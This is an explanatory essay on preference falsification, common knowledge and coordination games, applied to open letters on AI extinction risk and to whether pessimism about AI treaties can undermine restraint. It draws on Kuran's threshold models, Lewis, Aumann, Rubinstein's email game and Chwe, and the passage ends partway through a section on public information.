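# Preference falsification, common knowledge and open letters on AI extinction risk

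## What a public statement can reveal: background and terms

Open letters on AI extinction risk are short public texts in which researchers, executives and politicians declare that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or ask governments to limit its development. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best known of these letters. In a single 22-word sentence, it declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The many signatories included the heads of several leading AI companies.

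The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about AI's gravest risks, and that the one-sentence statement was meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures had such concerns. The organisers offered no argument, estimate or experiment to support the sentence itself. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that even people inside the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and Popular Science repeated his remarks in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

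Common knowledge is a technical term in philosophy and game theory that means more than "something many people know". If the organisers were right, readers could learn who is worried about AI, and who now knows it, even from a text with no new facts about AI itself.

### Hidden views and wrong guesses

Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist at Duke University, coined the term preference falsification in 1987 and developed the idea in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. An employee who dreads the office party but says "can't wait" is falsifying a preference. In an interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*,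 Kuran gave the examples of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who posed as a Christian for fear of the Inquisition and an intellectual who hides approval of a theory for fear of ridicule.

Knowledge falsification is the same act applied to beliefs about facts. An engineer who expects to miss a deadline but tells the client that everything is on schedule is falsifying knowledge. Kuran connects the two because someone hiding a preference usually has to hide the information behind it as well. For example, a researcher who does not want to look like an opponent of AI has a motive to state a lower risk than they believe. Silence is a borderline case, because someone who says nothing while colleagues laugh off a worry has not lied, but the colleagues will probably assume that person is not worried either.

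People can hide their views and still judge correctly what those around them believe. The only atheist in a devout village, for example, may go to church every week and be right about the neighbours' beliefs. In pluralistic ignorance, people also misjudge the group: most privately hold a view but think that most of the others do not. A familiar example is a lecture that nobody follows, where no one raises a hand and each student concludes that everyone else has understood. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s.

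In an early survey by Allport's student Daniel Katz, most white members of American college fraternities said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out. Those in favour were the majority but thought they were the minority. They held a mistaken second-order belief, which is a belief, true or false, about what other people believe. The review extends the point to shared worries such as climate change, where people hold back from acting together if they think others do not share their concern.

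### Mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that Peter, the instructor, will be late. This is mutual knowledge, because everyone knows the fact, but each student may think that nobody else does. Then one student says aloud that Peter will be late again. Everyone already knew this, but now everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The fact has become common knowledge.

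A group's knowledge of a fact can be described in levels. At the first level, K¹, everyone in the group knows the fact, which is called mutual knowledge. At K², everyone knows that K¹ holds, at K³, everyone knows that K² holds, and so on without end. The fact is common knowledge when all of these levels hold.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a compact mathematical form, which economists took up, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A mathematical treatment by Friedell, from 1967, is older than both. Lewis's definition, which Vromen (2023) quotes in full in *Reasoning with reasons*, starts from a public state of affairs, such as a remark that a whole class hears. A fact is common knowledge if this state of affairs meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that it holds,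 it indicates to everyone that everyone has that reason, and it indicates the fact to everyone.

A published letter with names under it seems likely to create common knowledge. But Lewis added that people must also share enough background to draw the same conclusion from the same event, and readers of an open letter may not. If half of them take an executive's signature as honest fear and the other half take it as a boast to advertise the product's power, it is common knowledge that the executive signed, but not that the executive is afraid.

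People can behave differently after hearing something they already knew, as an old puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two guests at a barbecue, Ruth and Omar, have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one guest has a messy face, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone messy has wiped. Ruth already knew that at least one guest had a messy face because she could see Omar, and Omar knew it because he could see Ruth.

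At the first ring neither moves. Ruth then reasons that if her own face were clean, Omar would have seen only clean faces, concluded from the cook's words that he was the messy one, and wiped his face at once. He did not, so she must be messy. Omar reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring both reach for a napkin. With three messy guests it takes three rings, with four it takes four, and so on. Without the cook's announcement, Omar would have had no reason to wipe his face even if he saw only clean faces, so Ruth could not have learned anything about her own face from his sitting still.

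Few dinner guests reason like this, and critics of the concept of common knowledge object that no mind can hold an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. Lewis's version largely avoids this objection because it requires only that people have reasons for each further step, not that they actually take it. For most purposes, it is enough that something is public and that everyone can see that it is.

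### Five researchers at a meeting

Suppose five researchers work on the same AI system and meet every Monday. Each privately thinks that the system's successors could be catastrophic, and each assumes that the other four do not. Any of them would raise the concern if they expected at least two colleagues to support them openly, but none of them expects that, so nobody raises it.

Now a departing colleague who knows all five takes each of them aside and tells them, in confidence, that the other four are worried as well. All five now know that all five worry about the risk, and Ana, one of the five, feels less odd. But Ana does not know that Ben had the same conversation. As far as she can tell, he still thinks he is alone and will stay silent if she speaks on Monday. All five expect this of each other, so nobody brings up the risk at the meeting, as before.

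Aumann offers a way to check this. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that can be reached by a chain of "for all she knows" steps. For all Ana knows, Ben heard nothing, and if he heard nothing, then for all he knows, Ana is calm. Those two steps reach a situation in which not all five worry, so their worry is not common knowledge. The departing colleague could go round again and tell each of them that the others know too, but each confidential round adds one level, so this would bring the group up to K² and would not establish K³.

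If the chair instead collects anonymous slips and announces to the room that all five wrote "worried", the chain cannot continue, provided they trust the chair. Everyone saw everyone else listening, so nobody can suppose that anyone present still feels alone. Ana can now count on the two voices she needs.

How much the announcement adds to the private conversation depends on what was holding Ana back. If she only feared that her colleagues would think her foolish, the conversation was enough, because it told her that they agreed with her. If she feared standing alone, she also needed each of them to know that the others agreed. The case for a public statement over a private word, or a survey result that each person reads alone, rests mainly on this second fear. If Ana is really afraid of her employer, neither the conversation nor the announcement may help her much.

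Hearing someone's opinion can change what listeners believe, as well as show them what the speaker believes. In Aumann's illustration, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who saw tails puts it at 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers, and both move to 1/2, because each can work out what the other saw. An expert's worry is evidence in the same way. If Ana leaves the meeting more worried than she came, she may have learned something about the AI system as well as about her colleagues. So a rise in public concern after an open letter is, by itself, weak evidence that people are revealing concern they had hidden, because some may have become concerned by taking the experts' word for it.

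### What politicians think they can propose

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can propose without others dismissing them as extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), Overton wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that does not contest elections can still influence policy. The Center gives the example of drink-driving, which American society treated leniently around 1980. Today, a politician who proposed weaker penalties for it would be very unpopular.

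The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes a formulation in which the window depends less on what politicians prefer than on "what they believe they can support and still win re-election". That is a second-order belief, and it can be wrong. A legislator who underestimates how many voters, donors and colleagues are worried about AI will see a narrower window than the one that exists. Correcting that estimate widens the window, even if no voters change their minds.

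Supporters of the 2023 statement had something like this in mind. A forum post announcing it, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, expressed the hope that it would bring extinction risk "further into the overton window". Strictly speaking, though, the window is a range of policies, so extinction risk itself cannot fall within it.

### A belief and a policy preference

People who signed the one-sentence 2023 statement said publicly that they believe the risk is serious and deserves priority. They did not commit to any measure. An executive can sign and keep building AI, believing that a careful company should build it before a careless one does, or that the remedy is more safety research. Conversely, someone may want strict limits on AI because of jobs or privacy but think extinction is far-fetched.

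In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a letter of the other kind, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reprints these conditions. These organisers also hoped to create common knowledge, but of the people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence".

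The 2023 list does not show that its signatories favour a ban, because the statement they signed did not call for one. Counting the names under the 2025 letter does not give the number of worried people either, because it leaves out those who dislike bans. In Kuran's terms, the 2023 statement could at most correct knowledge falsification, while the 2025 letter was aimed at hidden preferences.

### The two claims

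The statement claim is that a short signed statement can turn private worry about extinction from AI into common knowledge among influential people, and so make it possible to propose policies that once seemed fringe. Treaty pessimism is the view that countries cannot reach or enforce a binding international agreement to limit AI development. The pessimism claim is that people who voice this view in public can make hopelessness common knowledge, and so make a treaty less likely.

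Each claim depends on some people or organizations holding a view they don't state publicly. For the statement claim, these are people who worry about extinction, and their number depends on the date and the audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that, in September 2026, millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. A later letter saying the same would reveal less about researchers' views, though perhaps not about legislators'. For the pessimism claim, the hidden view is held by officials or companies that would accept limits if their rivals did.

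There must also be a mistaken belief about others. If worried people already know how many others worry, they learn nothing from the list of names. The pessimism claim depends on rivals underestimating each other's willingness to accept limits, and its supporters and the pessimists disagree about whether they do. If the pessimists are right, there is no willingness to underestimate, and saying so in public destroys no chance of a treaty. If they are wrong, people may still believe them, and a chance of a treaty could be lost. As Vromen notes, Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what a group takes for granted in this way need not be knowledge, or even true. For example, if the most senior of the five researchers says, "Nobody here would ever agree to slow down", and the others say nothing though each is privately willing, each of them will take the silence as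 agreement.

The event must also be public in the strong sense, meaning that the people who matter learn of it and know that the others have too. A one-sentence letter on front pages may well qualify. Treaty pessimism mostly reaches people through scattered remarks in essays, interviews and hearings with different audiences, so it is less obvious that everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

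Last, the event must cause people to say or do something different. For example, a legislator might sponsor a bill that had seemed too strange to support, or a diplomat might drop a proposal as hopeless. Causation is the hard part to establish, because AI systems grew far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and that alone gave people a reason to speak up, whether or not anyone had signed a statement.

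## Why people hide a belief and when they stop

Ana, one of the five researchers at the Monday meeting, would speak only if she expected two colleagues to back her. Timur Kuran's theory explains what determines that number, and why a group can stay quiet for years and then change its public position within days. Kuran developed it to explain political revolutions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) applied it to France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979. The 1991 article *Now Out of Never* extended it to the fall of communism in eastern Europe, and the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* applied it to public opinion in general.

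### What a person weighs

Someone with an unpopular view weighs three things before voicing it: how much they care about the outcome, what other people will do to them for speaking, and how uncomfortable it is to pretend. Kuran's book calls these intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility. Nobody enjoys pretending, but the discomfort differs between people and settings, as Kuran told Mounk.

In Kuran's 1989 model, people deciding what to say in public take the political outcome as given and weigh their reputation against their integrity. Kuran reasons that a lieutenant in the capital has more influence than a peasant in a remote region, but still too little to decide who governs. This is less convincing for a letter about AI, because the head of a large AI company may expect their signature alone to make news, and so has reason to consider its effects.

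Kuran draws reputation and integrity as curves. Straight lines make the reasoning easier to follow. Let S be the share of the group that a person expects to speak up, and x their private agreement with the view, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let k be how much they mind pretending, and c any penalty, such as a lost promotion, that speakers suffer however many they are. Finally, v is the value they put on the outcome and w is their influence over it, which Kuran in effect sets to zero. Speaking is then worth S + kx − c + wv, and going along with the accepted line is worth (1 − S) + k(1 − x). The two are equal when S reaches the person's speaking threshold, T:

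T = ½ × [1 − k(2x − 1) + c − wv]

A researcher who fully agrees that AI could cause extinction (x = 1) has a threshold of 20% when k is 0.6 and there is no penalty or influence. A colleague who agrees less firmly (x = 0.75) has a threshold of 35%. If their employer starts to punish speakers and c rises to 0.4, the first researcher's threshold doubles to 40%, though her opinion hasn't changed. If she minded pretending much more, with k at 1 and no penalty, she would speak even if no one else did.

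### Ten people

In *Now Out of Never*, Kuran imagines ten people who will each dissent publicly once a certain share of the group does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person at 0 speaks out whatever the others do, which brings public dissent to 10%. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so they keep quiet, and an outsider would think they were contented and the lone dissenter was a crank.

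Now suppose that a bad experience with an official lowers the threshold of one of the two people at 20% to 10%. That person speaks, which raises the share speaking to 20%. That is enough for the other person at 20%, who raises it to 30%, which brings in the person at 30%, and so on up to the person at 80%, who raises it to 90%. The tenth person wants unanimity before joining and stays silent. Eight people have changed what they say in public, although only one person's threshold changed.

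Small changes in the list matter a great deal. If the third person had needed 30% instead of 20%, the same bad experience would have produced only one extra dissenter. A low average threshold doesn't help much. If eight of the ten people had thresholds of 20%, one had 0 and one had 100%, the average would fall from 47% to 26%, but dissent would still stick at 10% because nobody would speak second. In each case, the share of people who speak next is the proportion whose thresholds are at or below the share already speaking. *Modelling social norms*, a review of such models, gives this calculation for a scheme by the sociologist Mark Granovetter.

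Dissent can also spread with the original thresholds if both people at 20% speak at the same moment. Each then has two companions, the other one and the first dissenter, who make up 20% of the group. Together the three make up 30%, and others follow until 90% have spoken. So the same ten people, with the same opinions and fears, can settle at 10% or 90% speaking out, depending on what they expect of each other. A joint statement is an attempt to move a group from the lower level to the higher one.

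According to Kuran, exposing hidden discontent starts a bandwagon only when "the stage is set", meaning that people's thresholds allow it. Otherwise, even a dramatic exposure does nothing. He proposed measuring how ready a society is by taking the size of the shift that could happen and subtracting the push needed to start it, both as shares of the population. For the ten people, the possible shift is 0.8 and the push is 0.1, which gives 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Computing this requires knowing everybody's threshold.

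For a long time nobody had measured people's thresholds, meaning how many others must support something before they will. Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, asked more than 5,000 American adults whether they would support affirmative action, depending on how many other participants did. The incentive was donations that the researchers made on participants' behalf, according to their preregistration, *Eliciting thresholds for collective behavior*. Most participants made their support conditional on the number of others, and their thresholds varied widely. The thresholds also shifted after federal support for affirmative action changed, although participants' beliefs and the benefits they saw in the policy did not. This is good evidence that thresholds exist and differ from opinions, but weaker evidence about AI researchers, who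 might risk a career rather than a donation.

### How to write a statement that people will sign

Most choices organisers make about an open letter change a term in the formula. Releasing all the names at once changes S, because each signer goes public alongside everyone else on the list. When people speak one after another, each looks only at how many have already spoken.

Collecting signatures in private protects early signers if the list stays short. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyses a strict version in which the organisers promise to publish the list only if enough people sign, say 200 members of a university faculty, and otherwise to destroy it. A survey might show that 200 professors agree, but it doesn't protect the first one to say so under their own name, who is still alone that day. Cashman distinguishes this problem from pluralistic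 ignorance because it can persist even when everyone knows what the others think.

The gain from a conditional promise can be modest. In one of Cashman's worked cases, a fifth of the group will sign whatever others do, the organisers publish the names once 70% have signed, and the penalty for being named falls steadily from 1 for a lone signer to 0 when the whole group signs. People will sign an open letter only if speaking out is worth at least 0.40 to them, compared with 0.31 under the conditional promise. About half of that 0.31 offsets the extra effort of signing, which is set at 0.06 per signer whether or not the list appears. If the effort rises above about 0.094, the advantage disappears. Trust matters even more. By Cashman's formula, the same figures mean that signers do better with an ordinary open letter unless they are more than 96% sure that whoever holds the list will not leak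 it. Organisers should also allow for people who sign and then back out, so if 200 names make a safe list and up to 20 signers might recant, they should wait for 220.

All this assumes that people are safer when more of them speak out. If an employer can punish the two-hundredth signer as easily as the first, there is no point in waiting for others to sign, and a long list may provoke a harsher response. People may also feel less need to join when they expect many others to, and Cashman cites evidence of this from protests in Hong Kong.

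Putting famous names first raises S by more than their number alone would, because Kuran weights people by their influence. Cashman's argument depends on a group like this, which he calls the vanguard. Its members are already public about their views or well protected, and there are enough of them to bring the list to its threshold when conditions are good. If there are so many that they always reach the threshold by themselves, the conditional promise adds trouble and no benefit. Famous names can also raise x, because some readers will trust them and become worried for the first time.

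A short text also raises x, which is agreement with the wording, because each further clause gives somebody a reason to refuse. Someone who agrees that extinction is a serious risk may balk at a date, a probability or a remark about a particular company. Leaving out policy demands raises x for the same reason. It probably also lowers c, since an employer has less reason to punish an employee for voicing a general worry than for calling for the employer's work to stop. But it lowers v too, because people who sign in order to get something done have less reason to sign a text with no demands.

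An anonymous option removes c, so signers no longer need others to sign with them, but it also gives no one else a public name to sign beside. Anonymous signatures can correct a mistaken belief about how many people are worried, particularly if someone trustworthy verifies the signers' identities and certifies the count. Cashman shows that a better-informed audience may never be enough for people whose main fear is exposure, who need others to sign by name alongside them.

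Because the statement is so short, readers learn little from it about which policies its signatories support. Suppose that the views of 100 researchers are spread evenly from 0 (no limits on AI) to 10 (an immediate ban). A sentence acceptable to everyone above 2 could get 80 signatures, but readers would know only that each signatory was somewhere between 2 and 10. A demand acceptable only to those above 8 could get just 20, but readers would know that each signatory wanted a ban or something close to it. The longer list is good evidence that concern is common, but poor evidence of support for any particular policy. A legislator who used to think few researchers were concerned, and now counts the list as 80 votes for a ban, has replaced one mistaken belief about what researchers think with another.

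Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person would rather riot than not, given everything they stand to gain or lose by it, but it doesn't show that they want a different government. A signature on an open letter likewise shows only that someone preferred signing to not signing.

### What silence can mean

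This explanation depends heavily on worries that nobody can see, and Kuran's own account of revolutions shows how easily people find such worries afterwards. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's own aides were trying to find him another place of exile, because he could stay in France only until April. Yet historians soon offered many reasons why the revolution had to happen. Kuran's explanation is that facts that fit the outcome stand out once it is known, and that people look for a cause as large as the effect. Thirty years after that account, Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, still held that revolutions are typically unforeseeable, because much of what decides whether a person joins a protest cannot be observed.

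That is a reasonable position, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because whether a group stays quiet or revolts, the outcome can be explained afterwards by how high its thresholds were. Kuran also chose three revolutions that happened, and left out countries where people were quiet because they had few complaints. Explaining a burst of open letters by fear that had been building up unseen has the same problem.

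Silence about AI risk has several possible causes, and a claim of falsification has to beat the alternatives. They should look different in private, and when circumstances change:

| Why a person is silent | Answer in a confidential survey | If speaking becomes safer | If colleagues turn out to be worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worry | Worried | Speaks | Speaks, if there are enough of them |
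| Indifference | No strong view | Stays silent | Mostly stays silent |
| Doubt | Unsure | Says openly that they are unsure | May start to worry, in private too |
| Disagreement | Not worried | Stays silent or argues | Stays silent or argues |

The case for preference falsification would be weaker if confidential answers matched public ones, or if protected people, such as the retired and the tenured, were no more outspoken than junior employees with the same private views. Doubt is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a doubter who hears that respected colleagues are worried may then speak up, just as someone hiding a worry would. Only confidential answers from the same people before and after they hear this can separate the two. A letter may also get credit for the effect of a rule change, since more people will speak if their employer relaxes its rules in the month the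 letter appears. Kuran observes that in France and Iran the regime had likewise eased its repression shortly before the revolt.

*Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* directly tests the idea that fear keeps people quiet, using a representative survey in Leipzig, where huge demonstrations in 1989 helped bring down the East German government. Whether people had expected repression made no difference to whether they took part. Political discontent did make a difference when weighted by how much influence people thought they had. Both findings count against the 1989 model, in which the penalties for dissent are central and personal influence plays no part. But the interviews took place in autumn 1990, after the regime had fallen, and people who had marched may have remembered themselves as braver and more influential than they had felt at the time.

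The theory also specifies little about who can see whose views. All ten people in Kuran's example know the exact share of dissenters, whereas researchers in a large company may know only their own team's views. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes a computer simulation built to test Kuran's model, which had to fill in details the model leaves open, including how much each person knows about the rest of the system. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes a simulation with chatbots in place of people. YS gave groups of chatbots a private objection to a rule, had one of them object openly, and found that with seven of the eight models, the others followed in at most 26 of 100 scenarios. Because chatbots have no jobs to lose, this result is weak evidence about human researchers.

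### Signing without believing

Pressure can also lead people to sign an open letter. In Kuran's 1989 model, everyone must take a side, whereas someone who ignores an open letter appears to have taken none. Silence may not protect them for long, though. Bac's *Opinion Expressions under Social Sanctions* models a debate in which silence can mark someone as holding the minority view and lead to punishment. Similarly, once most of a department has signed a letter, colleagues can see who hasn't and infer that they disagree.

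The formula allows for people who profess a belief they don't hold. Someone who rejects the view completely (x = 0), minds pretending as much as the first researcher did (k = 0.6) and faces no penalty for speaking has a threshold of 80%. Once that share of the group has declared itself worried about extinction, this person will do so too, without believing it. When the Shah of Iran founded a single party, most politically significant people hurried to join, and many said after the revolution that they had resented it. Within a few years of the party's founding, people who had prospered under the Shah were marching for his death. Kuran thinks this kind of pretence is why revolutionary governments distrust their own supporters.

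A long list of signatures can reveal hidden concern, but it can also overstate how concerned the signers are. Which is more likely depends on where they work. Employees who are worried about extinction have a reason to hide it if their managers find the subject embarrassing, whereas in a research group founded to prevent extinction, the people who aren't worried have a reason to hide their views.

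Testimony after the event has the same problem. Once an opinion is safe, people have a motive to claim that they held it all along. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog post that summarises Kuran's 1991 article, notes that latecomers to a movement claim to be long-time supporters, which draws in still more people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein says several people told him they had never liked diversity programmes but "couldn't say so until now". Some of them were surely telling the truth. A researcher who says in 2026 that they have feared AI for ten years may be telling the truth too, but an email from 2016 saying so would be better evidence.

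## When knowing what others think changes what states and companies do

A researcher who voices a worry is usually safer when colleagues voice it too, so learning that they share it helps her speak up. But a company deciding whether to stop training more powerful AI systems may react in either of two ways when it learns that its rivals also want to stop. It may be reassured, or it may be tempted to continue, because a company that keeps going while the others have stopped could take the whole market. Common knowledge helps in some of these situations and has no effect in others.

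### Three games

Suppose two AI developers, which may be companies or countries, each decide whether to restrain their work or race, without seeing the other's choice. What each developer gets depends on both choices. Higher numbers are better:

| Outcome for one developer | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
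| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best, but would rather race than be the only one to show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but likes racing alone best. In deadlock, each side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint.

Suppose one developer thinks the other will restrain with probability p. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Even a developer certain that the other will restrain gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. In deadlock, racing is better by an even wider margin.

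Suppose that a well-known expert declares in public that no rival will ever hold back, and p falls from 0.75 to 0.6. In the assurance game, the developer would have restrained before the statement, because restraint was worth 3 and racing 2.75. Afterward, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. The other developer heard the same expert and also races. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer races in both cases, because racing was ahead by 4.25 to 3 before the statement and is ahead by 3.8 to 2.4 after it. A hopeful statement that raised p from 0.6 to 0.75 would produce restraint in the assurance game and have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

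Beliefs about the other side can still matter in a prisoner's dilemma if the two developers meet again. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, a book on common knowledge, the Harvard psychologist Pinker (2025) notes that players who face the dilemma repeatedly can do well by answering restraint with restraint and betrayal with betrayal. Suppose that each developer restrains until the other races, and then races for good. A developer that breaks the restraint gets 5 in that round and 2 in every later one, while mutual restraint gives each developer 4 every round. Restraint then does at least as well as racing if the chance of a further round is at least 1/3, provided that the other side intends to reciprocate. With AI, however, the winner might be able to shut its rivals out permanently, in which case there would be no later round.

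A treaty is another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other side restrains would lower the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3, which turns the game into the assurance game. Both sides would gain from such a treaty, but drafting it and working out inspections takes years, and governments are unlikely to do that work if they expect the other side to refuse. So a public remark that treaties are hopeless could do harm in a prisoner's dilemma too, by discouraging negotiation. It would do no harm in deadlock, because neither side wants the treaty.

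Statements can also change the payoffs. If experts persuade a developer that it might lose control of its own system, the developer may value racing alone at 3 instead of 5. This is ordinary persuasion, and it could work on a government that had never hidden any worry. Common knowledge matters afterwards, because each side then needs to know that the other has also been persuaded.

### How sure a developer has to be

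Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. Racing could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy. They conclude that mutual restraint is so much better than racing that a state could hold back even if it was uncertain that its rival would do the same and inspections were far from perfect.

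The conclusion depends on the other payoffs as well as on how bad a mutual race would be. In the assurance game above, a developer loses 2 by restraining when the other races, and 1 by racing when the other restrains. For restraint to be worthwhile, the chance that the other will restrain must be at least the first loss divided by the sum of both, or 2/3. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance would drop to 22%. But if restraining alone meant subjugation, and was worth −6 instead of 0, it would rise to 89%. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, which raises the required chance.

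In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it was more than 90% sure that China would too. If the danger of war and political upheaval brought the total risk of building to 50%, being more than 50% sure would be enough. Much of the disagreement over whether states could trust each other is therefore about how dangerous they think it is to build a superintelligence first.

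### Why private assurances can fall short

If the chance that a rival will show restraint matters so much, the two sides have reason to reassure each other in private. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that in theory this can fail, however often they do it.

In the two developers' version of the game, the payoffs are normally those of the prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Sometimes, though, one company makes a frightening discovery in testing that only it can see, which turns the situation into an assurance game. Its computer automatically sends the rival a confidential message, the rival's computer automatically confirms receipt, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

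If no message reaches the rival, either nothing has happened or the first message got lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets the prior chance that nothing has happened at 51%. After receiving no message, the rival is about 99% sure that nothing has happened, so it races.

Next, suppose that the company that made the discovery sends its message and gets no confirmation. Either the message got lost (a 1% chance), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (a 0.99% chance). The rival is therefore slightly more likely than not to have heard nothing and to be racing. The company would hold back only if the chance that the rival will do the same were at least 2/3. That chance is below 1/2, so the company races despite its own discovery.

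If the rival confirms the message but hears nothing more, it can infer that its confirmation was probably lost and that the other company is probably racing, so it races too. The same reasoning applies after three messages, or thirty. The companies still race, even though each knows about the discovery and knows that the other knows. If the discovery had been common knowledge, both could have held back.

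Few executives would reason this way, and after half a dozen friendly confirmations most would probably trust each other. Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical in his abstract. The result also requires that restraining alone is bad enough for a 50% chance to be too low. But real private diplomacy has a similar weakness, because each side can always wonder whether the last assurance reached the people who decide, and whether they believed it. More meetings may not fix this. *Faulty Communication*, a later analysis of the game, found that the failure can persist among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, as when a government talks to Beijing on Monday and London on Thursday.

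### What a public event adds

If the two companies had been in the same room when the test result appeared on a screen, they would not have needed a message. Chwe (2001) argues in *Rational Ritual* that ceremonies, rallies and media events exist in large part to let people know that others have received the same information. Chwe gives the example of two co-workers on a crowded bus, separated by other passengers. A friend on the pavement shouts to both of them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. One hears the shout but cannot tell whether the other has, and so stays on the bus. The other may have heard it too and stayed on for the same reason.

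In Chwe's account, a public event both carries a message and lets the audience see who else has received it. Repeating a slogan adds nothing to its message, but makes listeners more confident that other people have heard it. News travels more slowly through a close-knit group than through scattered acquaintances, but members of the group have a better idea of what their friends know. By this reasoning, a list of signatures could have more effect among a few hundred AI researchers who read each other's work than among legislators from fifty states.

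Chwe looked for evidence in television advertising. People want some goods more when others want them, such as a film that friends will discuss or a computer that is more useful when others have one. Companies that sell such goods advertise more on popular programmes and pay more per viewer to do so. Chwe's explanation is that they pay extra because each viewer knows the audience is large. The evidence is indirect because popular programmes differ from others in many ways, although Chwe accounted for the age and other characteristics of their audiences.

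Pinker builds on this work and gives Apple's 1984 advertisement for the Macintosh as an example. It ran once, during the Super Bowl, and did not show the computer. Viewers learned that tens of millions of others had just heard of the Macintosh, which mattered because a new kind of computer is a poor purchase if nobody else buys one. Pinker's main illustration is the child who calls out that the emperor is naked. As with the student's remark that Peter would be late, one plain sentence is enough to create common knowledge. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports that, in the laboratory, more people risked working together after a loudspeaker announcement than after private messages.

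Pinker's *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge* describes censors in China who seem to act on the same idea. They take down posts that could help people gather, even posts that criticise the gathering, but are less concerned about complaints against the government.

This supports the statement claim in cases where people want to do what others do. Nobody in the emperor's crowd profits by bowing while the rest laugh, but a company may well profit by racing while the others hold back. Pinker distinguishes coordination problems, where people want the same outcome and lack only the knowledge of what others will do, from prisoner's dilemmas, where they have a reason to betray each other even when they know everything. An open letter could help a hundred frightened researchers speak in the same week and still leave their employers just as willing to race.

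Public events can also coordinate people on a bad outcome. *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), a Harvard Gazette interview about the book, mentions bank runs, currency attacks and recessions as events that economists have explained with common knowledge. A depositor who thinks her bank is sound will still take her money out if she expects other depositors to panic.

### Why public news carries extra weight

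Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, calculated how far people who want to act alike will lean on news that everybody has seen. In their model, each person has one public signal, which everyone receives and knows that everyone receives, and one private signal. Let a be the precision of the public signal, meaning how little error it tends to contain, and b the precision of the private one. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching others as opposed to being right. The weight that each person puts on the public signal is then

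a / (a + b(1 − r))

When a and b are both 1, someone who only wants to be right (r = 0) gives the public signal a weight of 1/2, while someone who cares equally about being right and matching others (r = 0.5) gives it a weight of 2/3.

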